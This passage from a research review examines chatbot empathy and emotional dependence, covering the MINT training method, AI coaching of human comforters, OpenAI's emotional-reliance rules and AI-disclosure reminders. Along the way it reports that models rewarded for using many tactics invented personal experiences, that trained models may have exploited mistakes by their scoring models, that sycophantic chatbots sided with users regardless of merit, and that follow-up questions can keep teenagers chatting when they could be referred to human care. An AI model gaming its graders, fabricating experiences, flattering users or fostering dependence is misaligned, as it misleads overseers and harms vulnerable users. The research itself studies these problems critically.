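None of these studies varied how repetitive the replies were, so none shows that repeated wording harms any group. The table rates confidence that each pattern is real, which takes less evidence than showing that chatbots cause it.

| Group | Best study | Design | Direction of the finding | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lonely adults (wellbeing) | Chiba University | One survey, 291 companion users among 14,721 adults | Stronger positive link between companion use and wellbeing | Low to moderate |
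| Lonely adults (dependence) | Liu, Shih and colleagues | One survey, 666 users | Stronger link between satisfying chats and dependence | Low |
| Older adults with few contacts | *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* | One survey, 427 people | More use; larger gap in loneliness, in favour of users | Moderate |
| Older adults who depend on AI | The same study | 168 users | Lonelier than other users | Moderate |
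| Children | Common Sense Media | One survey, 1,204 children | Daily AI users are lonelier; effect of comfort unknown | Moderate |
| Severe social anxiety | Wang and colleagues | One survey, 159 people | More willing to use chatbots; harm not measured | Low |
| Anxious attachment | Liu, Shih and colleagues | Exploratory analysis, 666 users | Stronger link between satisfying chats and dependence | Low |
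| Teenage girls in Japan | Cabinet Office survey, via Bernama | One survey of AI users | More likely to take worries to AI; effect unknown | Moderate |
| People prone to delusions | No group comparison | Incidents and a mathematical model | Possibly more harm from agreement | Very low |

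## Attempts to vary or restrain supportive language

Researchers have trained chatbots to comfort people in less repetitive ways, while companies and lawmakers have tried to stop that comfort from leading to dependence. The training made replies more varied, and in company tests, models followed new rules about attachment. There is much less evidence that these changes help users.

### Rewarding a model for changing tactics

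After measuring tactic stickiness, Zhan and colleagues built a training method to reduce it, called MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads a conversation and writes eight candidate replies to the latest message.
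2. A second model labels each sentence of each candidate with the empathy tactics it contains.
3. A program compares the candidate's mix of tactics with the mix in the previous reply, and scores it higher the more they differ. Another program scores its quality as counselling.
4. The two scores are added together, with a penalty for long replies, and the model shifts towards the candidates that beat the group's average.

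Without the quality score, the model could earn a high reward for any reply that was different, however useless. The comparison in the third step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. If `Q(k)` is tactic *k*'s share of the new reply and `P(k)` is its share of the previous one, the divergence is

`D = Σ Q(k) × log(Q(k) / P(k))`

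To calculate `D`, Zhan and colleagues divide each tactic's new share by its old share, take the logarithm, multiply by the new share, and add up the results for all ten tactics. They first add 0.1 to every count to avoid dividing by zero when a tactic is missing from the previous reply, and they cap `D` at 5.

Suppose the previous reply had two sentences of validation and two of advice. Three possible next replies would score as follows:

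| Next reply | D |
| --- | --- |
| Two sentences of validation, two of advice | 0 |
| Two sentences of validation, two questions | 1.22 |
| Two sentences of paraphrasing, two questions | 2.44 |

The formula does not reward new wording if the tactics stay the same. It also compares each reply only with the one before it, so a model could score well by alternating between two fixed mixes of tactics throughout a conversation.

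### What the training achieved

Zhan and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared MINT with training on quality alone and with a version that rewarded using many tactics in one reply. Each cell below gives the smaller model's result first.

| Training | Rated empathy (1–5) | Tactic stickiness | Tactics per reply |
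| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.60 / 3.75 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 4.5 / 4.7 |
| Quality only | 4.42 / 4.62 | 0.65 / 0.67 | 6.4 / 6.6 |
| Quality and change (MINT) | 4.54 / 4.67 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 5.0 / 4.7 |
| Quality and many tactics per reply | 3.56 / 3.49 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 8.6 / 8.8 |

MINT raised rated empathy by an average of 25.3% and reduced stickiness by 26.3% on the larger model. But training on quality alone raised empathy by 23%, so rewarding change added little empathy. Rewarding change mainly helped by preventing the extra repetition that came with quality training. The smaller model ended up exactly as repetitive as it was at the start.

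The larger model's behaviour does seem to have changed. Its replies contained as many tactics as before, but its stickiness was 0.42, slightly below the 0.47 expected by chance, so it was avoiding tactics it had just used. Instructing the untrained model to vary its tactics reduced stickiness about as much but improved empathy much less.

Rewarding many tactics within one reply backfired because the reward did not take the previous reply into account. The models learned to put almost every tactic into every message, which made repetition nearly unavoidable. The replies also became much more self-centred. On a scale where 5 is worst, the larger model's score for shifting attention to itself rose from 1.1 to 4.2. Self-disclosure is one of the ten tactics, so rewarding a chatbot for using them all encourages it to invent experiences.

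An AI judge gave all of the empathy scores. It agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, which was only moderately. The models that labeled tactics during training also measured the final stickiness, so some of the improvement could come from exploiting those models' mistakes.

The test's most serious limitation is that no live users took part. The models continued conversations between people, so the test shows that a model can write something different from another person's last reply, but not that it can keep varying its own replies.

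### Less harm, or just more engagement?

Much of MINT's improvement came from asking questions. The larger model's score for encouraging people to say more rose from 1.64 to 4.86 out of 5, which accounts for nearly three-fifths of its total gain in empathy. Its score for unsolicited advice fell by 45%.

Asking questions before offering validation could plausibly reduce harm. If a user says their sister missed a birthday dinner out of spite, a chatbot that first asks why she missed it avoids immediately endorsing that explanation. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, suggest that models could counter sycophancy by asking questions that help users reason, instead of validating them immediately. Validation might also mean more to users if it were not automatic.

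One argument against varying supportive language is that it could lead people to use chatbots more. Zhan and colleagues built MINT partly because people were less willing to return to repetitive chatbots. That correlation was weak, but if it reflects a real effect, stock phrases discourage use and varying them removes that deterrent. Common Sense Media (2025) criticises chatbots for keeping teenagers talking with follow-up questions when they should be referring them to human care. Some adult users had the same complaint.

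MINT rewards "Who else could you tell about this?" and "Do you want to tell me more?" equally because both count as questioning, even though the first might send someone to a friend and the second keeps them in the chat. Variety by itself therefore probably does little to protect users, and it could increase their use of the chatbot. A trial could settle this by varying only repetition and measuring time spent chatting and contact with friends.

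### Coaching people to comfort each other

AI can also help people get better at comforting each other. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort AI characters with troubles such as the loss of a job or a parent. Each person had three conversations of about four minutes. Between conversations, some received personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human expert, some got both, and some got neither.

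| Training | People who clearly improved | Gain in overall empathy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.9% | Comparison group |
| Videos | 9.0% | 0.55 standard deviations |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.98 standard deviations |
| Both | 26.3% | 1.26 standard deviations |

The coach and the automated judge both ran on GPT-4o and used the same principles, so people may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. But in a separate test, human raters also tended to prefer the conversations that the judge scored higher. Kumar and colleagues say that observers would prefer a coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the ratings suggests about 58% for an improvement of that size.

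To test whether people who learn from a chatbot start to sound like one, the researchers compared each participant's message with the most similar message by another participant in the same situation. They scored novelty as one minus that similarity. The AI coach alone caused no significant drop in novelty. By the third conversation, novelty was 0.024 lower with both the coach and the training videos than with no training, and 0.015 lower with the videos alone. Since the videos involved no AI coaching, some of the drop probably comes from teaching many people the same skills.

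Even the larger drop covers only roughly a tenth of the gap between AI and human conversations. Four AI models scored about 0.19, and randomly chosen human conversations on the same task scored about 0.44, although the models' scores compare repeated runs of one model, while the human scores compare different people. The best human conversations were more alike than average, at 0.35 to 0.38, which suggests that some similarity comes with skill.

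Coached participants rarely copied whole phrases. About a quarter of their conversations reused at least three consecutive words from the coach's examples, such as "it sounds like", but people say that without a coach too. The opening of the chatbots' template appeared in 12.5% of all conversations and didn't become more common with coaching.

These results are encouraging about coaching, but they don't rule out that people may copy the template from chatbots they use for comfort. This coach often told people not to give advice, whereas advice is a central part of the template. Someone who uses ChatGPT for comfort for a year would see its usual mixture of sympathy and advice, and for much longer than 20 minutes. To test this, researchers would need to compare how people comfort their friends before and after months of ordinary use.

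### Training against emotional reliance

OpenAI tries to restrain what its models say about relationships. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies or rated the model's answers. The company's main concern is exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

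In one example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them and points them towards other people, saying that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and that they deserve connection with others. The reply is still warm, though, and it still says ChatGPT can be there anytime and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier.

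OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that GPT-5's share of acceptable replies in difficult test conversations about emotional reliance rose from 51% to 98% after the October 2025 update. These scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's own rules. In a more independent comparison, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics they reviewed.

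OpenAI makes its tests deliberately hard, typically by using very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. In a newer version, another model plays a difficult user, so the conversation changes with each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies on emotional reliance 96.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considers the two comparable and saw no increase in bad replies in live experiments. On a separate set of tests for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%.

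OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the model shouldn't encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. For teenagers, OpenAI also trains it not to engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the test for emotional reliance in teenagers.

A model could pass all these tests while its users became more dependent, because the tests score replies and don't track what happens to users. Ordinary sympathy breaks none of the rules, yet in the four-week trial of warmer and colder models, warmth alone made people sadder when the chats ended. The rules should still help with the worst replies, such as encouraging someone to give up on their friends.

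### Break prompts and reminders

OpenAI has also added prompts suggesting a break during long sessions. These address how much people use the chatbot, not what it says to them, and the company's 2025 announcement includes no figures on whether people stop when prompted. Someone who depends on a ten-minute chat every night might never see one.

Lawmakers have concentrated on requiring reminders that users are talking to an AI. The best-known example is California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that California and New York require regular reminders. In the European Union, a duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026.

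The case for reminding people that a chatbot is an AI is strongest when they might not know. Gausen and Wallbridge (2026) point out in *Disclosure By Design* that people who mistake an AI for a human may reveal sensitive information, trust its advice too much or fall for fraud. Common Sense Media considers the lack of clear, repeated disclosure particularly dangerous for teenagers, who are still developing critical thinking. These arguments support disclosure but don't show whether repeating it reduces dependence.

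In two experiments, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A permanent banner saying the chatbot was AI, not human, had no detectable effect on trust, feeling understood or willingness to make amends.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested how 1,500 British adults responded to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and 13.1 with one, and the label didn't meaningfully change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. At least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. This probably explains why the label effect from earlier experiments doesn't carry over, because the alternative in those experiments was believing that a person had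 written the message.

Telling people something they don't know can work better. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed people the chatbot's instructions to persuade them, the shift in opinion fell to 6.3 points. But in the experiment on personal conflicts, a warning that the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong had less effect. It slightly reduced trust and willingness to return, but didn't reliably change how right people felt. The results don't rule out a small benefit of nearly 0.2 standard deviations. People who saw the warning also felt just as understood and cared for, and that feeling may be what draws lonely users back.

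Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. In an opinion paper described by UW-Milwaukee, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so reminders could encourage them to confide more and grow more attached. Reminders could also hurt isolated people whose only source of support is the chatbot. The researchers warn that reminders might contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join their chatbot. They mention a young person who expressed that wish before dying by suicide, but the case doesn't show that a reminder played any part.

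This warning is plausible, but the effect has not been measured. Both experiments lasted one conversation, and neither involved people attached to an AI companion. A better test would randomly assign regular users of AI companions to receive reminders or not for several weeks. It could use the weekly questions from Kirk and colleagues, such as whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions.

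Gausen and Wallbridge propose that chatbots should reveal that they are AI whenever a user sincerely and directly asks. This would avoid interrupting users who already know. However, they found that models disclosed this much less often during role-play, which is a large part of how people use companion chatbots.
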